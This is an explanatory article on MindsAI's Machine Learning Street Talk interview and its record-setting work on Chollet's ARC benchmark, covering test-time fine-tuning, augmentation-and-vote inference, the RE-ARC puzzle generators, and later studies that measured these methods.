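# Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman's Machine Learning Street Talk interview on ARC

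## ARC and the case against language models, 2019 to 2023

On 18 June 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk published an interview with Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who led the research team MindsAI, and a third guest, Michael Hodel. At the time, MindsAI held the top score on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, when he was a researcher at Google. He designed them to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. MindsAI used a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chollet and the organisers of later ARC contests had doubted that deep learning, the family of methods behind such models, could do well on the test.

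ARC is now called ARC-AGI-1, because harder versions followed it. Recent reasoning models come close to the maximum score, according to *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether such scores reflect real competence. At the end of 2023, the best entry solved only about a third of the hidden puzzles.

### What a puzzle looks like

Chollet set out ARC's format in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle has a few demonstration pairs, 3.3 on average, each made up of an input grid and its correct output grid. The solver has to work out the rule that links inputs to outputs and apply it to a new input, the test grid. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to produce the whole output grid, including its height and width, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid.

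The following puzzle is invented for illustration and does not come from ARC. Digits stand for colours, with 0 for black.

```
          Pair 1     Pair 2     Pair 3     Test
Input     0 0 0      3 0 0      0 0 0      0 0 0
          0 2 0      0 0 0      0 0 0      6 0 0
          0 0 0      0 0 0      0 0 4      0 0 8

Output    0 2 0      3 0 0      0 0 4        ?
          0 2 0      3 0 0      0 0 4
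          0 2 0      3 0 0      0 0 4
```

In each demonstration, the coloured cell spreads up and down until it fills its column. The test grid has two coloured cells, in colours that don't appear in the demonstrations. Most people would fill both columns and answer with three rows of 6 0 8. A program that finds the one coloured cell and fills its column would fit all three demonstrations but fail the test.

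Chollet designed the puzzles to require only knowledge that developmental psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early: that objects hold together and persist, that agents pursue goals, how to count small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry and containment. The puzzles contain no language and no pictures of real things. In Chollet's checks, each puzzle was solved by at least one of three people with high IQs.

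### Intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet based the puzzles on a definition of intelligence. He objected to judging AI systems by their skill at a given task, such as chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program's skill is not evidence of such an ability, because developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or with unlimited data, such as practice games.

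Chollet defined the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to three quantities. Priors are the relevant information a system has before it starts on a task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is the distance between the simplest behaviour that was good enough in training and the behaviour needed in the test.

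The formal version uses algorithmic complexity. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a string s, and H(s | t) is that length when the program gets t for free. Let S be the shortest program that solves a task to the required standard, R the shortest program that does best on the training examples, and M the system as it stands before training. Then priors P and generalization difficulty G are

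$$P=\frac{H(S)-H(S\mid M)}{H(S)},\qquad G=\frac{H(S\mid R,M)}{H(S)}.$$

Experience E adds up, over every training step t, how much the new data d could reduce the system's remaining uncertainty about the solution:

$$E=\frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t\left[H(S\mid M_t)-H(S\mid M_t,d_t)\right].$$

Intelligence over a range of tasks T is then

$$I=\underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_C p_C\,\frac{G}{P+E}\right],$$

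where θ is the skill level required, ω is the value placed on reaching it, and p is the probability of each course of training C that gets the system there. A system gains credit for tasks that demand something new and loses credit for the help it had. If it contains the solution from the start, P is close to 1 and G close to 0, so its intelligence on that task is close to zero however well it performs.

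An ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved, not a value computed from this formula, and Chollet acknowledged that ARC does not quantify generalization difficulty. The test is instead designed to limit priors and experience by giving every solver the same few demonstrations and using only new puzzles. A high score is evidence of intelligence only to the extent that these controls work.

ARC keeps some of its puzzles secret as a control. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests, but its author knew the type of puzzle in advance and had coded a method for it. Chollet argued that in such cases the developer solves the test and the program only carries out the solution. The puzzles therefore have to be unknown to both the system and its developers. Chollet called the ability to handle such puzzles "developer-aware generalization", and left some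 unpublished so that a public contest could enforce this condition.

### Public and private scores

The original corpus has 1,000 puzzles. Chollet published 400 for training and 400 for testing (the public evaluation set), and held back the remaining 200. The official contests scored entries on 100 unpublished puzzles (the private test set).

A score on the public evaluation set is not equivalent to the same score on the private test set. The public puzzles and their answers are on the internet, so a language model may have been trained on them. Developers can also study them and adjust a system to do well on them. Contest rules also make the scores differ in practice, because 2024 entries had to run without internet access and finish within 12 hours, which ruled out the largest commercial models.

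Even specialists have confused scores on the public and private test sets. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction and analogy, describes one case in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024). In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle and reached about 50%. The researcher Buck Shlegeris announced the result as far above the previous record of 34%. But MindsAI had set that record on the private test set, while Greenblatt had used a sample of 100 puzzles from the public one. Cole replied to Shlegeris's post. Greenblatt's method was also ineligible for the contest because it needed internet access and more time than the rules allowed.

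### Why language models looked unsuited

Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, appeared able to approach ARC. The most common reason given was the shortage of examples. Lab42, a Swiss institute, made this argument when it launched the first of its ARC contests, in *Echtzeit-Daten als Grundlage einer neuen Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2022), an article from Swico, the Swiss digital industry association. Deep learning usually needs millions of training examples and problems that resemble them. An ARC puzzle provides about three examples, and the next puzzle follows a different rule.

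Another objection was that a language model's fluent answers could come from the vast amount of text it has absorbed. Psychologists call the use of acquired knowledge crystallized intelligence and distinguish it from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. ARC tests fluid intelligence. Rolf Pfister, Lab42's head of research, told Swissinfo in 2023 that ChatGPT lacks any understanding of the world and is therefore unreliable.

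Chollet's formalism contains a subtler objection, because it separates the process that learns from what that process produces. A training algorithm for game-playing networks would count as an "intelligent system", while the finished network would be a "skill program", a fixed product with no intelligence of its own. On that view, a language model with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is also a product, and any intelligence was in the process that trained it.

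Cole and Osman (2025) reply to this objection in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*. A model with fixed weights can still pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, an effect called in-context learning, and they name this as a first candidate for the sort of learning ARC requires. They also accept part of the objection. Their solver includes the training algorithm as well as the network, and it keeps adjusting the weights during the test, a technique they call test-time fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a narrower set of examples.

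Early results favoured the doubters. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that no deep-learning entry scored above 1% in the first ARC contest, held in 2020 on the competition website Kaggle. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released the same year, scored 0% on the public evaluation set by direct prompting, which meant answering the puzzles as text without further training. Exposure to the published puzzles could only have helped GPT-3, so the zero is hard to explain away. Later models did somewhat better. Mitchell puts language models without elaborate prompting at roughly 10%, though on the easier training puzzles.

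These numbers are evidence about whether a network could score well when people used it in those ways. They don't show what a model might do after fine-tuning on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, or what a high score from a language model would mean. Under Chollet's definition, a heavily trained model could still score well, but its score would be weaker evidence of intelligence than the same score from a system with less preparation. Chollet had tried to rule out such preparation by choosing puzzles that are hard to generate automatically, but MindsAI later trained on automatically generated puzzles.

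### Program search and the ARCathons

The leading methods in these years searched for programs, as Chollet had recommended in 2019. A developer first writes a small programming language whose operations suit the puzzles, such as "find the objects", "reflect" or "fill a column". For each puzzle, the computer combines operations into candidate programs, keeps those that turn every demonstration input into its output, and runs the most promising on the test grid. This is induction, which means finding an explicit rule or program that fits the demonstration pairs and then applying it. The alternative, transduction, predicts the output grid directly without first writing down the rule.

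Induction lets a computer check a candidate program against the demonstrations before it commits to an answer. But the number of candidates grows very quickly as programs get longer. Rules that are short in words can also be long in code. The Swico article's example, "fill the areas enclosed by green with yellow", takes dozens of lines.

The 2020 Kaggle contest drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private test set by brute-force search over hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced a later version of the test. Searches of this type dominated for the next three years. Combining entries raised the score. Mitchell gives 31% for the two best 2020 methods together, while Lab42 put the record from combined solutions at 29%. Program search hardly showed more intelligence in Chollet's sense than language models did, since people had written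 the operations and the computer mostly added speed. Mitchell makes a similar complaint about brute force in general, and says it would be disappointing if such a search solved ARC.

Progress on the private test set then slowed, and Lab42 took up the contest. The institute opened in Davos on 1 July 2022 under the Mindfire Foundation to build human-like AI from small amounts of data. It ran competitions called ARCathons in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. ARC Prize, which took over the contests in 2024, thanks Hodel, Cole and Osman among the past participants.

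Lab42 set a target of 42% for the first ARCathon and looked for newcomers with unusual ideas. Its co-founder Pascal Kaufmann explained in the Swico article that, in his view, the usual deep-learning and machine-learning approaches had already proved unable to reach the goal. Academia Raetica's *Lab42* (2023), an article for a Davos newspaper, gives the results. Of 118 registered teams, a student from ETH Zurich came first, a Davos software company second and a Danish iOS developer third. Lab42 and the winner then raised the record to just above 30%, again by combining existing solutions.

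Cole and Osman report that an early version of the MindsAI method, which used a language model, took first place in the 2023 ARCathon. Their 2025 paper describes a transductive method, in which the model reads the whole puzzle as one line of text and writes out the answer grid. They tried having it write programs instead, but that did worse in their first trials. Mitchell, who pieced the method together from interviews and podcasts before the team published it, describes the model as generating programs, which does not match the paper.

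MindsAI's exact score in the 2023 contest is less certain than its win. Chollet and colleagues give the team 33% at the end of the competition, and Mitchell gives 34% for the same year. Both accounts date from the second half of 2024, when the team had already been improving its system for months, and neither reproduces Lab42's final standings. The figures are a fair guide to the record on the private test set around the end of 2023, but the official contest score may have been lower, and they do not show whether MindsAI shared first place.

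## What Cole and Osman said in the interview, June 2024

MindsAI had held the record on the private test set since 2023, but by June 2024 it had not published its method in detail. The interview gave other competitors an outline. When MindsAI raised its record to 41% in July, ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3* (2024) referred readers to the team's "recent podcast interview", probably this one, for an explanation.

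The episode is titled "Chollet's ARC Challenge + Current Winners" on YouTube and *New "50%" ARC result and current winners interviewed* in Machine Learning Street Talk's audio version. The "50%" refers to Ryan Greenblatt's GPT-4o result, which had just come out, not to a MindsAI result. Tim Scarfe, who runs the podcast, hosted the episode, and Cole and Osman's later citation of it also credits Keith Duggar, a regular on the show. The interview dates from 18 June 2024. Some references date it to 2023, the year MindsAI won the ARCathon, but Cole and Osman's 2023 publication was a written article for Lab42.

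Hodel, the third guest, was a researcher in Zurich who wrote programs that generate ARC puzzles. The podcast introduced him as a collaborator, and by July ARC Prize listed him as a member of the team.

### The scores given with the episode

The official score was 33% on the private test set. Machine Learning Street Talk also printed a quotation from an unnamed speaker, who said that MindsAI's system solved 54% of the public evaluation set and that 60 to 70% was "seemingly possible" with an ensemble, which combines the answers of several solvers.

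Slightly different numbers appear elsewhere. Commenters on Greenblatt's post, *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, found that this is partly because ARC originally allowed three guesses per test grid, while the 2024 leaderboard counted only two.

| Score | Puzzles | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 100 private | MindsAI's official record | Machine Learning Street Talk |
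| 34% | 100 private | The same record, apparently with two guesses | *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* and a comment on Greenblatt's post |
| 37% | 100 private | The best score with three guesses | A comment on Greenblatt's post |
| 54% | 400 public | MindsAI's system on the full public evaluation set | Machine Learning Street Talk |
| 60–70% | Public evaluation set | An estimate for an ensemble | Machine Learning Street Talk |

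The difference between 33% and 34% is about one puzzle and could come from rounding or a slightly later run. ARC Prize also gives 33% as the record at the start of its 2024 contest.

The gap between 33% and 54% is much larger, and other systems had a similar gap. ARC Prize tested several on the public puzzles and a new hidden set, and published the results in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. The winning program from 2020 scored 39% on the public puzzles and 17% on the hidden set, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% and 14%. Greenblatt's method was an exception, with 42% and 43%. Besides prior exposure to the public puzzles, ARC Prize suggested that the gaps might arise because the sets were small or because nobody had calibrated their difficulty. A commenter on Greenblatt's post quoted Chollet as saying that he made the private puzzles last and that they were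 "more unique and more diverse".

The ensemble estimate of 60 to 70% on the public puzzles would fall to about 37 to 43% on the private test set if an ensemble lost the same share of its score as the team's system did. The estimate therefore does not mean that MindsAI was close to 60% on the private set.

### The method and the forecast

Cole and Osman described two rounds of fine-tuning. They first trained a language model on a large dataset generated for the purpose. During the test, they trained it again on the demonstration pairs of the puzzles it had to solve. The first round needed generated data because, as Mitchell points out, the 400 published training puzzles are far too few to fine-tune a large network.

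They also tried several ways of representing the grids for the language model. If a 30-column grid is written row by row as one line of text, two cells that touch vertically end up 30 cells apart, and a vertical line is scattered across the sequence. Other representations can make such patterns easier to find. In later work described in the team's 2025 paper, Cole and Osman trained their model to translate grids between encoded images, plain text, English descriptions and computer code.

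The guests expected accuracy to pass 50% with further improvements. They presumably meant on the private test set, since their system had already passed 50% on the public one. They would need to solve at least 18 more of the 100 private puzzles. By July they had solved eight more, for a record of 41%.

### RE-ARC and the rise from 1% to 23%

In the interview, Hodel talked about generating ARC-like puzzles to train models. His best-known work of this kind is RE-ARC, a set of programs that produce new examples for the 400 published training puzzles. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) explains how he built it.

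For each puzzle, Hodel worked out the rule and wrote a generator, a short program that returns one random example of it. The generator varies features such as grid size and the number and colours of objects as widely as the rule allows. If the original examples all had the same grid size but the rule didn't require it, Hodel let the size vary. When a rule was easier to run backwards, he had the generator make the output grid first and derive the input from it.

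Hodel also wrote a verifier for each puzzle, a second program that turns any valid input into the correct output. An example stays in the dataset only if the verifier's answer matches the generator's. Every generator can produce at least 10,000 different examples, and the code makes about 1,000 verified examples per second for a typical puzzle.

Users can also control difficulty. If a grid may be 1 to 30 cells high, for example, setting the difficulty range to [1/3, 1] limits the height to between 10 and 30. Hodel offers a rough score for sorting finished examples as well:

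$$\text{difficulty}=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{P}{1800}+\frac{S}{10}+\frac{O}{P}\right),$$

where P is the number of cells, S the number of colours and O the number of objects, counting each connected patch of one colour as an object. The figure 1,800 is the number of cells in two grids of the maximum size. Hodel intended the score mainly as a starting point for other researchers. It does not measure how unfamiliar a rule is, which is the kind of difficulty that matters most for Chollet's definition of intelligence.

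RE-ARC supplies unlimited examples of 400 rules, but no new rules. Hodel distinguished within-task generalization (solving new examples of a familiar puzzle) from across-task generalization (solving different but related puzzles), and called the second "much more relevant". The private test set requires across-task generalization. According to ARC Prize's July newsletter, Hodel also made tens of thousands of new puzzles with the small programming language he had written for ARC.

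This distinction helps explain two scores that Guillermo Barbadillo, a competitor in the 2024 contest, recorded on 2 August in his working notes, *Iteration 4. Test time fine-tuning* (2024). By his account, the MindsAI team had said in an interview that a model trained on RE-ARC would get "like 1% on the test set", and that "active inference", their name for fine-tuning during the test, would raise this to 23%.

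The wording is probably a paraphrase, because it refers to MindsAI's techniques as "their techniques". Barbadillo did not name the interview, though the June episode is the most likely one, or say which test set the team meant. If the figures are right, a model that had seen huge numbers of examples of 400 rules could apply almost none of what it had learned to new rules until it trained on the new puzzles. Barbadillo found a smaller gain in his own first trial, in which he fine-tuned Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, and then trained it further at test time. The extra training raised its accuracy on evaluation puzzles from 6.5% to 16.8%.

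Researchers were still using RE-ARC at the end of 2025. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) classifies RE-ARC's puzzles by how well they suit transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and puts 35.3% of them in the low-affinity categories. More examples may not be enough for those puzzles.

### The name "active inference"

In machine learning, inference means running a trained model to get an answer. Greenblatt's post quotes Chollet complaining that language models are "basically frozen at inference time". MindsAI's model kept learning during inference, so its inference was "active".

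The neuroscientist Karl Friston had already given the name to a much broader theory of how living things perceive and act, and Mitchell warned readers not to confuse the two. Machine Learning Street Talk's listeners had particular reason to confuse them, because four episodes earlier the podcast had interviewed Thomas Parr about his book on Friston's theory.

In Friston's theory, an organism has a model p of how hidden causes s produce its observations o, and a set of beliefs q about those causes. It acts to keep surprise low, where surprise is −ln p(o), a number that grows as an observation becomes less probable under the model. Surprise is hard to compute directly, so the organism minimises an upper limit on it called free energy:

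$$F=-\ln p(o)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\right]\ \geq\ -\ln p(o).$$

The second term measures how far the organism's beliefs are from the best ones it could hold given what it has observed. The organism can reduce that term by changing its beliefs, and it can also act on the world and so change what it observes, which is the "active" part of the theory. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning. In it, an agent chooses the actions that best distinguish rival explanations, much as a scientist designs an experiment.

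MindsAI's technique partly resembles the first half of this. Fine-tuning makes the correct output grid more probable under the model, so it reduces a kind of surprise. But the system takes no actions to gather information. In the invented puzzle from the previous section, every demonstration has a single coloured cell, so the solver can't be sure what happens when there are two. An agent of Friston's kind would look for a demonstration with two, but MindsAI's system could only train on altered copies of the demonstrations it already had.

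Cole and Osman later changed the name, calling the technique test-time fine-tuning in their 2025 paper. The new term also appears in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Test-Time Adaptation*, a March 2025 episode with Osman as the only guest.

### Cole on abstraction and fluid intelligence

On a forum run by Numenta, a company that studies the brain to build AI, Cole describes himself as a clinical psychologist and software developer who thinks the human mind and AI can each help explain the other. On OpenAI's forum, where he posts as jackcole, he says he also makes brain-training games and hopes to contribute to artificial general intelligence through intelligence testing, training algorithms or theory.

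Cole's most detailed account of abstraction came a year after the interview, in the June 2025 paper with Osman. Cole and Osman argue that ARC puzzles are closer to problems of perception, in which the hard part is noticing which features of the grid matter, whereas Chollet favoured program search. In one of their examples, the answer is the colour of the line that doesn't cross any other. A solver might first guess that it is the colour of the thinnest line, because that fits the first few demonstrations. It then reads every grid with line thickness in mind and overlooks the crossings. To recover, it has to look at all the grids again with a different idea of what is relevant.

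Cole and Osman call this reframing, and think that fine-tuning a network during the test lets it do this. To them, an abstraction is a way of seeing the grids, learned through training, that the solver may never express as a rule. They compare this with human solvers, who usually find it easier to draw the answer than to write a program that produces it, and they cite the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget for the point that fully specifying a process can be harder than carrying it out. They also doubt that a solver can start from a fixed list of objects, because what counts as an object changes from puzzle to puzzle.

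Cole and Osman place fluid intelligence in the process of learning. They call ARC a reliable test of "the efficiency of the learning process itself", because knowledge from earlier training helps little with a new rule. Yet they also report that they needed extensive training on ARC puzzles to get their best scores. They argue that this training teaches a model how to approach a puzzle and leaves it to work out the particular rule, which would make the two statements compatible. In their account, the model learns to prefer simple rules, to check a guess against every demonstration, and to recognise that each input belongs with an output.

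### Whether the method kept to the spirit of the test

The guests debated whether their approach stayed true to the "spirit" of Chollet's measure of intelligence. According to the show notes, they had some concerns but agreed that their solutions were promising and could be adapted to similar problems.

Chollet's definition supports both the concerns and the optimism. A large dataset of ARC-like puzzles supplies a great deal of the priors and experience that the definition discounts. The people who write the generators also have to anticipate what kinds of rules might appear in the test, much as ANALOGY was written for a known type of puzzle. But fine-tuning on a few demonstration pairs is an attempt at the efficient learning that the definition rewards. Rotating or recolouring those pairs gives the model more to train on without revealing more about the hidden answer, though it relies on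 the developers' prior knowledge that such changes leave the puzzle solvable.

The reported rise from 1% to 23% supports the guests' position because it suggests that practice on known rules achieved very little by itself. It doesn't show how much of the gain depended on that practice. To find out, the team would have had to apply the same test-time training to a model that had never seen an ARC-like puzzle.

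In their later paper, Cole and Osman offer another defence of the method, which is that program search also depends on human preparation. People have to tell the computer to look for a rule that connects inputs to outputs and to check it against every pair, whereas a network can learn to do both from data. But MindsAI's data came largely from puzzle generators that people had written for ARC, and adapting the method to another kind of problem could mean writing new ones.

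## How test-time fine-tuning works and how it was tested, 2024 to 2025

Cole and Osman published a detailed account of MindsAI's method in June 2025, a year after the interview. By then other researchers had reimplemented its central step, test-time fine-tuning (TTFT), and measured how much it improved performance.

### The network and its training

MindsAI started from LongT5, a language model that can read long inputs. Its encoder reads the whole puzzle, and its decoder writes the answer one symbol at a time. Most current language models have only a decoder and process text from left to right, so they read a demonstration's input grid before they have seen its output. LongT5's encoder can relate every cell in the puzzle to every other cell. Cole and Osman found that LongT5 did much better than decoder-only models of similar size, although they couldn't tell whether this two-way reading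 or some other part of the design made the difference.

The network receives each puzzle as a line of text, with a digit for each colour and a space between the rows of a grid. In the invented puzzle from the first section, the first input grid becomes `000 020 000` and its output becomes `020 020 020`. Labels mark the demonstration pairs and the test grid.

Before any test, MindsAI trained the network on ordinary language tasks, computer code and ARC-like puzzles. Code raised ARC scores more than the language tasks did. Cole and Osman think code helped more because continuing a half-finished program requires close attention to what came before, such as the current value of each variable.

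Many of the ARC-like puzzles came from programs that combined simple grid operations at random. For these, the network learned to predict both the output grid and the names of the operations, which worked better than learning either alone. In other puzzles, it had to repair a damaged symmetrical pattern or continue a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell's next colour depends on its neighbours. The team deliberately gave more information in the demonstrations than a solver would need. When demonstrations left a rule ambiguous, the network tended to memorise the missing part instead of inferring it from the puzzle.

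### Training on the test puzzle

At test time, TTFT turns the demonstrations into practice puzzles by hiding one of the known answers.

The invented puzzle has three demonstration pairs, which can be labelled A, B and C. Holding out each in turn gives three smaller puzzles:

| Demonstrations shown | Pair to solve |
|---|---|
| B and C | A |
| A and C | B |
| A and B | C |

A square has eight rotations and reflections, counting the one that leaves it unchanged. Applying each of them to all the grids in the three practice puzzles gives 3 × 8 = 24 puzzles. The colours can also be swapped. The three pairs use four colours, including black, and there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to replace them with four of ARC's ten. That makes 24 × 5,040 = 120,960 versions, although some are duplicates.

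These changes also alter the rule. In the original puzzle a coloured cell fills its column, but after a quarter turn it fills its row. A network that memorised "fill the column" would fail on half of the 24 puzzles. To do well on all 24, it has to infer the direction from the demonstrations.

Training then adjusts the weights to make the hidden answers more probable. Let (xₖ, yₖ) be the demonstration pairs, j the pair held out, t a transformation of the grids and colours, and p the probability that a network with weights θ gives to an answer. Training lowers the loss

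$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{j,t}\log p_\theta\left(t(y_j)\,\middle|\,t(x_j),\ \{(t(x_k),t(y_k))\}_{k\neq j}\right).$$

MindsAI picked a pair to hold out, then applied randomly chosen rotations, reflections and colour changes and shuffled the order of the remaining demonstrations, rather than working through a fixed list of 24 puzzles. After training briefly on the resulting examples, the network attempted the real test grid.

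The team updated all the network's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common alternative that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. Cole and Osman chose full updates for simplicity and reliability, but did not rule out that lighter methods would work.

Besides helping the network to reframe a puzzle, they expected TTFT to make it more accurate at applying a rule it had already found.

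### Choosing an answer by vote

A decoder that always writes the most probable next digit can ruin a grid with one early mistake. MindsAI therefore used beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and drops the least probable at each step.

The team combined this with AIRV, short for augment, inference, reverse augmentation and vote. The solver rotates or reflects the whole puzzle, predicts an answer, and turns that answer back to the original orientation. For a quarter turn of the invented test grid, a correct run looks like this:

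```
Test input    Rotated      Prediction    Rotated back
0 0 0         0 6 0        6 6 6         6 0 8
6 0 0         0 0 0        0 0 0         6 0 8
0 0 8         8 0 0        8 8 8         6 0 8
```

The solver repeats this for other orientations and counts how often each answer appears. With eight orientations, the vote might come out as follows:

| Answer in the original orientation | Votes |
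|---|---|
| Both columns filled: `608 608 608` | 5 |
| Only the left column filled: `600 600 608` | 2 |
| Only the right column filled: `008 608 008` | 1 |

The first answer wins. Since the contest allowed two attempts, the solver could submit the second as well.

Cole and Osman argue that voting works because wrong answers can differ from each other while correct ones all match, so mistakes tend to split the vote. This holds only when the mistakes differ. If the network had learned the wrong rule from the demonstrations, that only one cell ever spreads, it could make the same mistake in most orientations, and the wrong answer would win.

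### How much each step added

Cole and Osman tested three sizes of LongT5 on the 100 puzzles of the private test set. Each run had two hours on a single graphics processor and two attempts per test grid. The team trained the base model on all its data, but had the resources to train the small and large models on only about 10% of it.

| Model | Training data | Neither method | AIRV | TTFT and AIRV |
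|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | About 10% | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Base | All | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large | About 10% | 10 | 18 | 26 |

The paper's headline claims are that AIRV improves the score by up to 260% and TTFT by a further 300%. Both figures are for the base model, and they give the new score as a percentage of the old one, not the increase. AIRV raised the score from 5 puzzles to 13, which is 2.6 times as many, or an increase of 160%. TTFT then raised it from 13 to 39, which is 3 times as many, or an increase of 200%.

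The first ratio is unreliable because the plain network solved only five puzzles, and one more would have lowered the ratio to about 2.2. The AIRV runs also used beam search, which may account for part of their gain. The evidence for TTFT's contribution is stronger, since it added 26 puzzles for the base model, though the experiment did not include TTFT without AIRV. The pattern resembles the rise from 1% to 23% that MindsAI had reportedly described in an interview.

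The large model did best without TTFT, but the fully trained base model overtook it when both used TTFT. Cole and Osman conclude that extensive practice on ARC-like puzzles matters most when combined with TTFT. They suggest that this practice moves basic knowledge about the puzzles into the network's early layers, leaving the later layers free to learn a new rule. The table can't establish this, because the models differ in both size and training data, and a larger model completes fewer training steps in two hours. But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, since the small model trains fastest and still gained less from TTFT than the base model.

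### Rebuilding the method from interviews

Barbadillo rebuilt the method for the 2024 contest, before the 2025 paper came out, from what MindsAI had said in public. His *Solution Summary* lists the June podcast and a separate interview with Cole as sources, and quotes MindsAI naming three components, which are training on synthetic and augmented data, test-time fine-tuning, and AIRV. The podcast episode's notes linked to a written interview with Cole, so all three components were probably public by June 2024. Barbadillo had to make "educated guesses" about the rest, including how to turn demonstrations into training examples.

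He also settled on holding out one pair at random. His model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a decoder-only language model with half a billion weights. He first trained it on 1,420 different puzzles from public collections, both to solve them and to invent new input grids for them. During the test he used LoRA to train a separate copy for each of the 100 private puzzles, for about 300 steps each. Each copy made 96 predictions under different transformations, and a vote selected the answers.

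With test-time fine-tuning, one of Barbadillo's models solved 33 private puzzles instead of 11. This strongly supports MindsAI's account, because he used a different network and different training data and was scored on the same unpublished puzzles. It also shows that the technique doesn't depend on LongT5's encoder or on updating every weight. His final score of 40% is weaker evidence, since he combined the network's answers with those of the program search that won the 2020 contest.

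### Which parts of test-time training matter

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analyzed the technique more systematically in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). They cite the June podcast for MindsAI's results and trace test-time training to earlier work on language and image recognition, so MindsAI adapted an existing idea to ARC.

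They built practice puzzles by holding out each demonstration in turn, and trained a separate set of LoRA weights, called an adapter, for each test puzzle. They then removed or changed one part of the method at a time and counted how many of 80 puzzles from the public evaluation set the model solved.

| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Trained only on the held-out answer, not on the demonstrations shown with it | 26 |
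| Compressed weights to save memory | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Each pair learned alone, with no other demonstrations in view | 18 |
| No rotations, colour changes or other transformations | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

The transformations made the largest difference, because without them a puzzle with three demonstrations provides very little training data. The format also mattered, since a network trained on each pair alone can only store the rule in its weights, while one that sees the other demonstrations is also trained to work out the rule from examples, as the test requires.

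Akyürek and colleagues got modest results from individual orientations and much better results by voting across them. They voted first to select the best answers within each orientation, then to select the best overall. This scored nearly as well as a perfect judge, who would pick the right answer whenever any orientation had produced it.

They also list initial training on similar puzzles as one of the three crucial ingredients, after comparing their models with one that had received no ARC training. Test-time training needs a prepared network to work well, which is relevant to how much of MindsAI's gain depended on earlier practice. But more preparation did not always help. Adding puzzles written by GPT-4 to the RE-ARC examples lowered the score after test-time training by 5%, and a network's score before such training was a poor predictor of its score afterwards.

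The method solved 47.1% of all 400 public evaluation puzzles with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The paper gives that network's score without test-time training as 18.3% in a table and 39.3% in the text. The lower score is probably right, because the table assigns 39.3% to another team's network. When Akyürek and colleagues applied their method to that other network, which also has 8 billion parameters, it scored 53.0%. Combining it with the other team's program-writing model raised the score to 61.9%, slightly above the 60.2% that people average on the same puzzles but well below the 97.8% that the best human solvers reach.

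These scores are not comparable with MindsAI's on the private test set, and the researchers had tuned their method on 80 of the public puzzles. They couldn't enter the contest because their system took about 12 hours to run 100 puzzles on a much faster processor than the contest provided. An entry from MIT and Cornell University scored 62.8% on the public set but only 47.5% on 100 unpublished puzzles reserved for a separate leaderboard. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes that leaderboard as open to systems with internet access and more computing power. Test-time training clearly helped on unfamiliar puzzles, but the claim of average human performance is based on the public ones.

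### Programs and direct answers

The other team, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), tested MindsAI's preference for transduction (predicting the grid directly) over induction (finding a program first) in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*.

Li and colleagues trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same generated puzzles. One copy learned to write the output grid, and the other to write a Python program that produces it. To make the puzzles, the researchers wrote programs by hand, 100 at first and later 160. Language models varied and recombined these programs to produce up to 400,000 new puzzles.

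The two copies solved a similar number of test puzzles, but each failed most of the puzzles that the other solved. Chance alone did not explain this, because models of the same kind kept solving the same puzzles when the researchers retrained them from different random starting points. Programs did better at counting and at combining several operations, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

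To combine them, the solver samples many programs and uses one that fits every demonstration. If none fits, it falls back on the direct prediction. About 9% of the programs that fitted the demonstrations still gave a wrong answer on the test grid.

| System, after training on the 400,000 puzzles | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 29.1% |
| Direct prediction with test-time training | 39.3% |
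| The same, with answers ranked across transformed copies | 43.0% |
| Programs, 20,000 samples per puzzle | 38.0% |
| Combined system | 56.75% |

The conference version of the paper, by Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), gives 54.4% for the combined system, because the system did not yet include the ranking step.

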